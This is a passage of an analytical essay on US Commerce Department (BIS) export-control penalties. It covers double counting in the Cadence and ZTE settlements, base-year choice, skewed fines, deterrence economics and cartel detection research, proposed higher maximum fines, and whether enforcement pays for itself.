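Court-ordered sums are even less certain to be collected. A judge can order a defendant to forfeit $70 million even if the defendant no longer has the money. Restitution orders may also overlap. In a case about stolen government optical devices and gas masks, four defendants each owe $618,750. If the court made them jointly liable for one loss, as courts often do, the victim can recover that sum only once, but BIS has counted it four times.

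The largest overlap is probably in the Cadence case. The administrative fine, the criminal fine and the apparent forfeiture add up to $219.1 million, two-thirds of the 2025 total of $324 million. Miller & Chevalier puts the company's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. The suspended half of the BIS fine accounts for $47.7 million of the difference, and credits between agencies of the kind Bosch received may account for the rest. Counting only what Cadence had to pay would reduce the 2025 total to about $245 million. The Justice Department can also include the criminal part in its own total, so adding several agencies' annual totals together would count the same dollars twice.

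The Commerce Department has not always treated suspended money the same way. In March 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to a $1.19 billion penalty for illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) put BIS's share at $661 million, including $300 million suspended for a seven-year probation. The Justice Department's share was $430 million and OFAC's was $100.9 million, according to the National Law Review's *ZTE Corporation Enters US$1.19 Billion Settlement*.

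In April 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut ZTE off from American exports. Under the *ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Settlement Agreement*, BIS agreed to lift the ban in return for $1 billion and another $400 million that ZTE had to place in escrow. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross put ZTE's total at $2.29 billion, according to the American Journal of Transportation's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*. The 2017 and 2018 settlements as announced add up to $2.59 billion. Reaching Ross's figure requires leaving out the $300 million suspended in 2017 while including the $400 million suspended in 2018. One reason to treat them differently is that ZTE had to hand over the escrow money in advance. But by the same reasoning, Commerce would also have to leave out half of Cadence's fine, for which BIS required no escrow.

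### The choice of base year

Kessler compared 2025 with 2024. The table below compares the same $324 million with every year that has enough available figures. The rows for 2017 and 2018 count only ZTE, so the true totals were higher. Those two rows also leave out OFAC's share.

| Year | Administrative penalties, $ million | Court-ordered sums, $ million | Total, $ million | 2025 total as a multiple |
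|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2007 | 6 | 27 | 33 | 10 |
| 2017 (ZTE only) | 661 | 430 | 1,091 | 0.3 |
| 2018 (ZTE only) | 1,400 | – | 1,400 | 0.2 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 32.9 | 2.1 | 35.0 | 9 |
| Fiscal 2021 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 18.1 | 18 |
| Fiscal 2022 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 26 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 303.4 | 14.1 | 317.5 | 1.02 |
| 2024 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 2025 | 108 | 216 | 324 | 1 |
| January to June 2026 | at least 291 | not published | – | – |

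The 2007 figures come from that year's *BIS Annual Report*, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 2020 and 2021 figures come from two summaries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the 2023 figures come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. The 2026 row is the sum of four settlements with Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR.

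Penalties in 2025 were 26 times those of 2022, about the same as those of 2023, and less than a quarter of what ZTE alone agreed to in 2018. Kessler called earlier penalties "anemic", which is fair for 2022 and 2024 but not for 2023, when BIS under President Biden imposed more in administrative penalties than it did in 2025.

Nearly all of the 2023 total came from the $300 million fine on Seagate, which had kept shipping millions of hard drives to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped because of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), called this the "Largest Standalone Administrative Penalty in BIS History". "Standalone" excludes ZTE, whose fines were part of settlements with several agencies. BIS and Peters use the same qualifier when they call the Applied Materials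 fine the second largest. Miller & Chevalier omits it and calls that fine the second highest in BIS's history, although both ZTE fines were more than twice as large.

Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, penalties rose 26-fold, faster than the increase Kessler cited. By the same reasoning, enforcement under Biden would have improved 26-fold in one year and weakened by 95 percent the next. No other figure in the annual reports changed that much. From 2022 to 2023, convictions rose from 58 to 67, end-use checks rose from 1,151 to 1,509, and warning letters fell from 517 to 515.

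Kessler has a case for starting from 2024, because it was the last full year of the previous administration and so is the natural base for comparing the two. Complaints that fines were low also came from outside his own side. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS had not imposed fines "sufficiently robust to compel better compliance", and that Congress had not given the agency enough money to do its job.

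BIS made a similar claim in 2021, from an even smaller base. In September of that year its acting head, Jeremy Pelter, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that penalties for illegal exports to China had risen sharply. *US penalties for technology sales to China have soared this year* (Delaney, 2021) reports $1,858,000 in criminal fines and $4,048,000 in civil penalties. *China-Related Enforcement Penalties Significantly Rising This Year, BIS Official Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2021) gives the total for 2020 as about $60,000, which makes the rise almost a hundredfold. Delaney describes the $60,000 as criminal fines only, in which case criminal fines rose 31-fold. One fine of $469,060, on the chip-equipment company Dynatex, was nearly eight times the $60,000 reported for 2020.

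Yet BIS's civil penalties for all destinations fell by 70 percent, from $32.9 million in fiscal 2020 to $9.8 million in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Over the same period, its administrative actions rose from 31 to 57 and convictions from 36 to 50. An official could have described the year as a collapse or a record, depending on the measure he chose. When the commission asked what had caused the rise in China-related penalties, Pelter said he wasn't sure and would get back to them.

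Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* reports that the 2020 total of $32.9 million was nearly double the fiscal 2019 amount, although the number of convictions was the same in both years.

### Why one case can decide a year's total

The largest fine of fiscal 2025 was 530 times the smallest. When amounts differ that much, the sum follows the biggest one, and the others hardly register. Statisticians call such data skewed. The same thing has happened in nearly every recent year:

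| Period | Largest administrative fine | Share of all administrative penalties | All other fines together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Seagate, $300 million | 99% | $3.4 million |
| 2024 | TE Connectivity, $5.8 million | 57% | $4.4 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | Cadence, $95.3 million | 88% | $12.8 million |
| January to June 2026 | Applied Materials, $252.5 million | 87% | $38.7 million |

The rows for 2024 and 2026 are based on the fines that law firms, trade publications and BIS have reported, so a few small ones may be missing.

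Economists who study market concentration have a way to express this as one number. If sᵢ is the share of the total that comes from fine i, the effective number of fines is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

If the ten fines of fiscal 2025 had been equal, N would be 10, but they were so unequal that N is 1.3. The $108.1 million total therefore gives about as much information about how BIS treats exporters as 1.3 cases would.

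The date of a single settlement can therefore reverse a trend. Applied Materials settled on February 11, 2026. If the company and BIS had agreed on the same fine six weeks earlier, for the same violations and on the same evidence, administrative penalties would have come to about $360 million for 2025 and about $39 million for the first half of 2026. Kessler would have had a 36-fold increase to report for 2025, but in July 2026 he would have had to explain a steep fall instead of announcing a doubling.

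One large case can also make up most of a year's penalties at the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. It imposed more than $1.5 billion in civil penalties in 2023, its most in more than 15 years, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Of that, $968 million came from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The remaining $500 million or more probably still made 2023 a strong year by OFAC's standards. But a reader who saw only the total could not tell whether OFAC had become stricter with everyone or had finished one very large case.

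### Comparisons that one case cannot swing

Counting cases instead of adding up fines keeps Cadence's penalty from dominating the total, but case counts can also mislead. Settlements appear to have held nearly steady between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, although the administrative actions BIS completed fell by almost two-thirds, from 147 to 53. The 53 actions were 29 denial orders against people with criminal convictions, 13 temporary denial orders and 11 settlements. In fiscal 2023 BIS issued 102 denial orders after convictions and issued or renewed 35 temporary ones, which leaves about ten settlements if it counted actions the same way in both years. The same subtraction for fiscal 2022 leaves four.

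Most of the drop comes from denial orders, most of which follow convictions in earlier years. Renewals also inflate the count. BIS renewed its order against Ural Airlines on October 4, 2024 and again on September 30, 2025, so one Russian airline accounts for two of the 53 actions.

Medians give some support to Kessler. The median is the middle value, so the size of the largest fine does not affect it. The median was $500,000 for the five known fines of 2024 and about $1.5 million, three times as much, for the six that BIS imposed between January and September 2025. The mean for those six is $17.3 million because of the Cadence fine. One of the six, the Haas fine, dates from three days before Trump took office, but leaving it out hardly changes the median. With five or six cases a year, a single unusual settlement can still shift the median considerably, so the tripling is only suggestive.

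Without the largest fine in each year, the total roughly doubled, from $4.4 million in 2024 to $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, while the full administrative total rose almost elevenfold. Whether to include a penalty as large as Cadence's depends on the question. It helps show how much money BIS can extract from a large company, but it obscures how BIS treats ordinary exporters.

Averages over several years make the choice of base less important. The totals for 2021 to 2024 average $91 million a year, and 2025 was 3.6 times that. The average combines three fiscal years with one calendar year, so it misses the last quarter of 2023. Without Seagate, it drops to $16 million, the same as in 2024. This helps Kessler in one respect, because his base year, 2024, was typical of what BIS and the courts imposed when no very large case closed. Without Cadence and the helicopter case, the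 2025 total is about $30 million, a little less than double the $16 million.

Inflation makes little difference between 2024 and 2025, but it matters over longer periods. ZTE's $1.4 billion would be about $1.75 billion in 2025 dollars if adjusted at the same rate as the fixed sum per violation since 2018. Consumer prices rose by a little over half between 2007 and 2025, so the fiscal 2007 total of $33 million is worth roughly $50 million in 2025 dollars. That is more than the 2025 total without its two largest cases, and it came from 75 administrative cases and only 16 convictions.

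Grouping fines by the year of the conduct would change the annual totals most. Of the $291 million in fines from the first half of 2026, $288.7 million is for violations at Applied Materials and Bosch that began in 2020, so 2020 would become the year with a large total. Another $1.5 million, from Exyte, would count toward 2021. Similar delays between conduct and settlement occur under the boycott rules, which bar companies from joining certain foreign boycotts. Miller & Chevalier notes that BIS published one settlement under these rules in 2025, for conduct in 2019.

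Counting fines by the year of the violation always makes recent years look clean. Under the five-year deadline, the total for shipments made in 2024 will not be complete until the end of 2029 at the earliest. Insurers have the same problem with claims that arrive years after an accident, and they estimate the missing claims from how the totals for earlier years grew. Analysts could do the same for export fines if BIS published the dates of the violations next to the dates of its orders.

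Penalties can be grouped by technology and destination right away. Of the $108.1 million in fiscal 2025, $103.5 million concerned semiconductors and electronics, including the design software. Cases involving China totaled $100.1 million, those involving Russia $5.4 million and those involving Iran $1.1 million. Haas's $1.5 million fine covered both China and Russia. Excluding Cadence, electronics still make up almost two-thirds of the remaining total, mostly because of a $4.25 million fine on Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, which sent Huawei about 1,650 power controllers, power stages and demonstration boards. These components manage electrical power in devices.

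The total for finished AI chips was zero in fiscal 2025, and none of the four named 2026 settlements adds to that category. Percentage changes can't be calculated from zero, and the first large case will make the total jump. If the Super Micro prosecution ended with a court ordering forfeiture of a tenth of the $2.5 billion in servers, that $250 million would equal three-quarters of the total BIS reported for 2025. It would be counted in the year of the sentence, regardless of how much smuggling was happening by then.

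## Whether larger fines deter violations

A year's penalty total can rise for three reasons. Exporters may have broken the rules more often, the authorities may have caught a larger share of them, or the average fine may have gone up. Multiplying the three factors gives the total:

penalty total = V × p × F

V is the number of violations, p is the detection probability (the share of violations that the authorities discover and punish), and F is the average fine per punished violation. The table below starts with 1,000 violations, a 2 percent detection probability and an average fine of $1 million, and then varies these factors.

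| Scenario | Violations | Detection probability | Average fine | Penalty total | Violations that go unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million | 980 |
| More violations | 4,000 | 2% | $1 million | $80 million | 3,920 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 8% | $1 million | $80 million | 920 |
| Larger fines | 1,000 | 2% | $4 million | $80 million | 980 |
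| Fewer violations, better detection | 250 | 8% | $1 million | $20 million | 230 |

Total fines rise from $20 million to $80 million if the number of violations, the detection rate or the average fine quadruples. The public is best off in the last row, where total fines are unchanged.

BIS's 2025 figures show that settlements held roughly steady and indictments rose far more slowly than the penalty total, so nearly all of the growth in penalties came from a higher average fine, as the administration intended. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a plan to raise fines substantially, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025).

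Penalty figures cannot separate the number of violations from the share that BIS catches, because BIS sees only the violations it catches. Fifty punished violations could be half of 100 or 1 percent of 5,000. In February 2026, Peters, BIS's enforcement chief, testified to Congress that violators "exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities", which is a reason to suspect that violations were rising.

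Higher fines or better detection should discourage violations. If doubling the average fine cut violations by more than half, total penalties would fall.

### When a violation pays

The standard account of how punishment affects the number of offences comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. If an offence brings income Y, and the offender faces a probability p of a punishment worth f, the expected benefit is

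p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f lowers the result, so either should reduce offences, though Becker allowed that the effect might be negligible. He also wrote the number of convictions as the detection probability times the number of offences, which is the penalty formula above without the average fine.

A company that only counts dollars will break the rules if its gain exceeds the probability of punishment times the fine. Suppose an exporter illegally sells goods worth v at a profit margin of m, so that it gains m × v. For expensive goods, the most BIS can fine is twice the transaction's value, or 2v. The fine alone deters the sale only if

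p × 2v > m × v, or p > m/2

If the margin on a sale is 20 percent, the probability of detection has to exceed 10 percent for the fine to deter the sale. The relevant margin is the extra profit over the best legal alternative, so an exporter with a queue of permitted customers has little reason to sell to a forbidden one unless it pays a premium.

The fixed sum per violation makes the threat much stronger for small sales. A $10,000 sale that earns $2,000 in profit carries a maximum fine of $374,474. At that maximum, a detection probability of about half a percent is enough to make the sale unprofitable on average. The law therefore gives BIS more leverage per dollar of sales over a seller of machine parts than over a seller of AI servers.

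Most companies pay less than the maximum fine, so deterring them requires a higher probability of detection. The next table gives the break-even point for three sizes of fine.

| Profit margin | Fine of half the value | Fine of twice the value | Fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |

Bosch's pre-tax profit on its sales to Huawei was about 16 percent of their value. BIS fined it half the value, so a company that expected the same treatment could expect to profit unless the chance of being fined was above 32 percent. At the maximum fine, that threshold would have been 8 percent. GlobalFoundries paid 3 percent of the value of its wafers. A fine of that size could not deter a sale with a 20 percent margin even if BIS caught every violation.

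Delay weakens fines further. If a company pays five years after the sale and can earn 8 percent a year on its money in the meantime, each dollar of the fine costs it only 68 cents in money at the time of the sale, and the 10 percent threshold rises to almost 15 percent. However, these thresholds apply to the chance of ever getting caught. For a scheme that lasts five years, a 10 percent chance overall means only about 2 percent a year.

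### Sanctions other than fines

Fines are only part of what an exporter risks. Seizure costs a smuggler the goods as well as the profit. If the authorities seize a share s of shipments before the buyer pays, the smuggler's expected profit per shipment is

(1 − s) × m × v − s × (1 − m) × v = (m − s) × v

Smuggling loses money once the share of shipments seized exceeds the profit margin, even if nobody pays a fine. To eliminate a 20 percent margin, authorities would need to seize one shipment in five. If each seizure also led to a maximum fine that the smuggler actually paid, one in fifteen would be enough. BIS reported 232 seizures and 705 detentions in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, but those counts cannot be compared with these thresholds without an estimate of the number of illegal shipments.

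For a large exporter, losing its export privileges can matter more than the fine. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from exports and makes $20 million on an illegal sale of $100 million. With the maximum fine of $200 million, the sale loses money on average only if the chance of punishment is above 10 percent. If one punished company in ten also lost its privileges for a year, the expected cost of punishment would rise by $100 million and the threshold would fall to 6.7 percent. Damage to a company's reputation lowers the threshold further. Prison threatens managers themselves, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine.

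Fines matter least to offenders who cannot pay them. Suppose a smuggler makes $10 million by moving $50 million worth of servers, hides the profit and keeps only $1 million where the authorities can reach it. The maximum fine is $100 million, but the authorities can collect only $1 million, so the fine would not deter the smuggler even if detection were certain. A smuggler in a country that will not extradite may face no sanction beyond the loss of the goods.

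Some legitimate companies are also too small to pay their penalties, which BIS can suspend. In April 2026 it announced a $1.7 million penalty against a California manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The penalty was more than four times the value of the goods, but BIS suspended it, as KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports.

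### Certainty against severity

In the version of Becker's model where offenders consider only expected dollars, doubling the probability of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Judges have long believed that detection matters more. Becker quoted Lord Shawness, who called certainty of detection "far more important than severity of punishment", but Becker remarked that none of the prominent theories explained why. In his model, offenders respond more strongly to the probability than to the fine only if they enjoy taking risks.

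Later research mostly supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed this research several times, concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, endorses his view in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), describing the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

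The evidence against severity as a deterrent comes mainly from studies of long prison sentences. In California, where a third serious felony could mean 25 years or more, researchers compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried for a second but convicted of something lesser. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower in the group that faced the long sentence. The threat did deter some crime, but the estimated cost of imprisonment far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes, and homicide fell no faster than in cities with similar earlier trends. In Florida, offending hardly changed at 18, when adult courts and their heavier sentences take over. In a national survey, young men put their risk of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but the study found no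 convincing evidence that they offended less.

The evidence that more certain punishment deters crime comes from changes in policing. When terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., increased the number of police around the National Mall, by about half according to anecdotal reports, crime there fell by a statistically significant amount. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime there fell 6 to 13 percent compared with the rest.

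Nagin attributes most of this effect to police acting as "sentinels," whose presence stops people from committing crimes. He finds the evidence that solving more crimes deters new ones much weaker. BIS mostly works after the fact, and nearly all its end-use checks follow a shipment, although a check on delivered goods may still discourage the next diversion.

Two of Nagin's observations suggest caution about applying these findings to exporters. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud, which visible policing does less to deter, rose less. Export violations resemble fraud far more than robbery. Nagin also argues that severity has diminishing returns. His evidence shows that adding years to an already long sentence deters little further crime, but it leaves open that raising a mild punishment could have a large effect.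 In a randomised trial of ways to collect court-ordered fines, for example, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people pay. By that reasoning, a fine of 3 percent of the goods' value is low enough that raising it could deter many more violations.

A case can also fail at any stage of enforcement, since BIS has to notice a violation, investigate it, bring a charge and impose a sanction. Nagin notes that the evidence for the deterrent effect of certainty is almost entirely about the first stage, apprehension. Kessler's complaint that staff had more leads than they could handle concerns the later stages. A company that BIS has noticed but not contacted has no reason to feel caught.

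### What cartels reveal about companies

Most research on corporate deterrence is about cartels, groups of competitors that agree to fix prices. Like chip diversion, price-fixing is deliberate, profitable and hidden.

Some countries once allowed cartels, so researchers can study how cartels behave without enforcement. In *Does enforcement deter cartels*, Bos, Davies and colleagues (2018) compared how far legal and illegal cartels raised prices above the competitive level, known as the overcharge. They reasoned that enforcement should eliminate cartels with small overcharges, because the profit would not cover the expected penalty. It should also hold down the largest overcharges, because very high prices attract attention and tempt members to cheat. Illegal cartels did have fewer very low and very high overcharges than legal ones.

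Bos and colleagues call their result tentative. Most of their legal cartels date from before 1945 and most of the illegal ones from after it, so other changes in the economy could explain part of the gap, even though they adjusted for observable differences. The study also measures the effect of having any enforcement at all, so it does not show whether larger fines would deter more. If the same argument applies to exports, enforcement removes the least profitable violations first. For example, if BIS caught 5 percent of violations and always imposed the maximum fine, companies that considered only profit would give up sales with margins below 10 percent and keep making the more profitable ones.

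Estimates of how much harm cartel enforcement deters vary, but they are large. Bos and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which enforcement prevented at least seven times as much harm as the detected cartels caused. Davies and Ormosi, using deliberately cautious assumptions, estimate that detected harm is at most a sixth of all potential harm and that deterrence removes at least twice as much harm as detection does. These estimates support Kessler's argument. If export enforcement works similarly, most of its benefit comes from sales that companies never make, which penalty totals cannot include.

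Tougher policy doesn't always measurably change behaviour, though. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that a stronger amnesty policy, which spares cartel members that confess, had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up. High real interest rates did make break-ups more likely, probably because they make companies less patient.

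The trend in cases may be more informative than any single year's count. Bos and colleagues describe earlier work on the American leniency programme, after which cartel discoveries jumped and then settled below their old level. One would expect this pattern if enforcers first caught more cartels and companies then formed fewer. A study of several countries' competition authorities likewise found that cases rose for years and later declined. If BIS's crackdown is working, its cases should eventually fall because companies commit fewer violations, while its detection effort stays the same or grows.

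### Estimating the share that nobody catches

Break-even calculations need a value for p, the probability of detection, which BIS's annual report does not provide. Cartel researchers have two ways to estimate this probability using only data on offenders who were caught.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated the chance of getting caught from how long cartels lasted. If cartels have a constant chance of ending each year, their average duration is one divided by that chance, so mostly short cartels imply a high chance of getting caught. From American cases, they estimated that the yearly chance of indictment was at most 13 to 17 percent.

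Lawyers and economists often treat that figure as the detection rate, which is a mistake. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, point out that cartels also collapse on their own, when members quarrel or the market changes. If c is the yearly chance of collapse and d the yearly chance of discovery, a cartel survives the year with probability

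S = (1 − c)(1 − d)

Durations can be used to estimate only S, not c and d separately. Suppose S is 85 percent. If discovery accounts for all of the remaining 15 percent, the authorities eventually catch every cartel, but if it accounts for only 1.5 percentage points, about 90 percent of cartels escape. Harrington and Wei conclude that the share that escapes cannot be inferred from durations, and admit that one of them had made this mistake in earlier work.

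*A tip of the iceberg* (Ormosi, 2011) borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist tags 100 fish in a lake, returns them, and later nets 50 fish, of which 5 have tags. The second net caught 5 percent of the tagged fish, so if all fish are equally easy to catch, the lake holds about 1,000. In Ormosi's version, the tagged fish are companies the European Commission has caught in cartels, and the recaptured fish are companies it catches again.

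Because companies come and go, Ormosi also had to estimate the chance φ that a company stays catchable from one year to the next. A company that the Commission catches in year 1, misses in year 2 and catches again in year 3 has a probability of

φ₁ × (1 − p₂) × φ₂ × p₃

The method combines such probabilities for every company and finds the values of φ and p that best fit the record. Ormosi's data covered 110 cases up to 2005 and 492 companies, including 94 repeat offenders. The estimated yearly detection rate was below 20 percent in all but three years, and often below 10 percent. The published version, *A Tip of the Iceberg* (Ormosi 2014), again put the rate at less than a fifth, using data on 588 companies.

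The estimates cover only companies that the Commission has caught at least once. Companies that never get caught are presumably harder to catch, so Ormosi treats the figures as upper limits. He also found that only 29 percent of companies remained catchable a year after their first capture, compared with 88 percent in later years. Some of the rest may have stopped fixing prices and others may have learned to hide it, but the method cannot distinguish between them.

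Harrington and Wei suggest that their reasoning may extend to drug gangs and counterfeiting rings, which also end either by discovery or on their own. Applying the duration method to export violations requires the start and end dates of each scheme, which BIS publishes only for some cases. The violations by Exyte, Applied Materials, Bosch and the California brush maker lasted about 12, 20, 48 and 36 months. Their average of just under two and a half years implies that roughly 40 percent of such schemes end each year. Four cases are far too few for a serious estimate, and the result mostly illustrates Harrington and Wei's objection, because it includes endings that BIS's detection did not cause. Bosch, for example, stopped its sales and reported them itself.

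The ecological method needs enough repeat offenders, and it assumes that a company caught once can be recognized if it is caught again. Ormosi could follow companies through mergers and name changes because European cartel members were mostly established businesses, but a smuggling network can close one shell company and open another. BIS would have to track the people behind the companies, and even then a network that replaced its front men would look like a new offender.

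Ormosi's method does help in judging Kessler's claim because it estimates the detection rate separately for each year. If the number of caught violations rose while the detection rate stayed constant, violations must have increased. If the detection rate rose faster than the number caught, Kessler could argue that violations had fallen.

### The case for a higher maximum

Peters made the administration's case for larger fines in his February testimony. He called the current maximum too low to punish and deter offenders or to create "a culture of compliance in companies", and compared the fixed sum with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that the law allows for illegal arms exports. He argued that violators should face meaningful costs and that companies should have a financial reason to invest in checking their customers.

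Several bills would raise the maximum fines. Congressman Keith Self (2025) introduced one in November 2025, arguing that consequences should be "real, not symbolic". It would raise the fixed maximum to $1.2 million and the alternative maximum from twice to four times the transaction's value. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim introduced a companion bill in June 2026, which the Senate sent to its Banking Committee, according to Legilist's *S 4883* (2026).

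Becker's model supports larger fines. Raising the probability of detection costs money, because BIS needs more agents, analysts and prosecutors, while raising the maximum fine costs the government almost nothing. Under the bills, the maximum for Applied Materials would have been $505 million, and the detection probability at which an illegal sale with a 20 percent margin breaks even would fall from 10 to 5 percent. If BIS cannot soon hire the staff to catch more violations, larger fines are the cheapest way to make violations riskier at the current detection rate.

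Supporters of larger fines can also point to bribery law. In 2008, the German company Siemens agreed to pay American and German authorities $1.6 billion for foreign bribery. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Clarity Amid Trade Compliance Confusion* argues that boards of directors took the risk seriously and companies invested heavily in compliance only after that. This is plausible, but the institute sells compliance training and bases its claim on observation rather than measurement.

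There is much less evidence that export fines deter violations. Axelrod, the enforcement chief under President Biden, made the same argument, saying that penalties "send a powerful message" to build effective compliance programmes early, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration*. Neither Peters nor Kessler gave Congress any figures on compliance spending, staff or rejected orders. The Bosch case offers anecdotal evidence both ways. A supplier warned Bosch about Seagate's fine, which had evidently made the supplier more careful, but Bosch's managers read the warning and kept selling.

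The comparison with arms exports is also weaker for expensive goods than for cheap ones. Twice the value of any transaction above $600,000 already exceeds $1.2 million, and large orders of AI servers cost far more than that. For those orders, the change that matters in the bills is the increase from twice to four times the value.

Many fines would stay the same even after that change. Bosch's, for example, would have been no larger under the new law, because BIS starts from the legal maximum only in egregious cases. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would also apply the new limits only to violations committed after it takes effect. Settlements usually come about five years after the first violation, so the larger fines would mostly arrive in the early 2030s.

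Larger fines may not prompt more companies to confess, which would have improved detection, because they don't change whether confessing is cheaper than staying silent. In an egregious case, disclosure halves the maximum fine, F. A company that confesses pays at most F/2, while one that stays silent faces an expected fine of up to p × F, where p is its chance of getting caught. Confessing is therefore cheaper only if p exceeds one half, however large F is. Companies also have other reasons to confess, including that BIS closes most cases without a fine.

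Many violations happen without anyone weighing profit against penalty, as when the Bosch employee confused two rules. A larger fine can reduce such mistakes only if it leads companies to spend more on learning the rules. Meanwhile, Commerce is engaging less with industry, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026).

### Smuggling networks

A higher maximum fine would do the least to deter people who deliberately smuggle AI chips. Peters testified that violators use increasingly complex international networks to disguise what they do, making them hard to detect. Smugglers who expect nobody to trace their shipments have no reason to care whether the maximum is two or four times the shipments' value.

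In fiscal 2025, defendants convicted after BIS investigations owed an average of about $5,200 in criminal fines, excluding the Cadence and helicopter cases. Prison was the heavier punishment, averaging roughly three years per defendant. The pending bills would raise only the civil maximum, so a smuggler whom the Justice Department prosecutes would face the same criminal fine and prison term as today.

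Measures that raise the chance of getting caught would reach these offenders more directly. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* reports that BIS asked Congress for nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers stationed abroad for fiscal 2027. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* puts the cost of the agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million. Congress had already raised the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Additional agents could pursue leads that BIS now leaves unpursued, and seizures hurt smugglers who would never pay a fine. But more agents will not necessarily catch more smugglers, since BIS could assign them to large companies that have already confessed.

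Larger fines could still affect smugglers indirectly, through the companies that supply their servers. A manufacturer or distributor that feared a penalty of four times the value of an order might ask harder questions about a new customer with no data centre. Those companies would then act as Nagin's sentinels, making smuggling harder even if no smuggler were fined. This is probably the best argument for a higher maximum fine for AI hardware violations, but BIS has hardly tested it, since none of its large recent fines concerned finished AI chips.

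## What happens when an agency is judged by its fines

Kessler cited the penalty total in July 2026 while asking Congress for money. Committee members asked why BIS had issued so few new rules and added so few names to the Entity List. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026), he replied, "I do not think that more regulation equates to more national security", and invited Congress to judge him and the agency by enforcement.

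A penalty total tends to become a worse measure of enforcement once people's budgets and reputations depend on it. If nobody gains from a high total, it is a by-product of the cases that agents thought worth pursuing. If officials do gain, they have reasons to raise it in ways that don't stop any exports, such as choosing cases by how much the target can pay or hurrying a large settlement into the current year. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. It can happen without dishonesty, because an agent with two promising leads who knows that headquarters reports penalty totals will probably lean towards the one likely to bring the larger fine.

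### The claim that enforcement pays for itself

In February 2026 Peters told a House subcommittee that BIS "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs". In fiscal 2025 his enforcement unit received $87 million and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, or about $3.20 for each dollar of funding. In April Lutnick told House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves through fines and bring in "way, way more revenue", Roll Call reported. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq quotes him as saying that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", and suggests that the budget "could also be a revenue model".

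Peters's claim still holds after some obvious deductions. Restitution goes to victims, BIS suspended or credited about $50 million of the fines, and the government may never collect the $70 million forfeiture in the helicopter case. That leaves about $154 million, or nearly $1.80 per dollar of funding. But most of it came from Cadence, and without that case the unit would have brought in about 30 cents per dollar.

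It brought in about the same amount the year before. The fiscal 2024 figures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025).

| $ million | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | 86 | 87 |
| Civil penalties | 6.5 | 108.1 |
| Criminal fines | 5 | 84.0 |
| Forfeiture | 3 | 81.5 |
| Restitution | 15 | 5.3 |
| Total | about 29.5 | 278.8 |
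| Total per dollar of budget | $0.34 | $3.20 |

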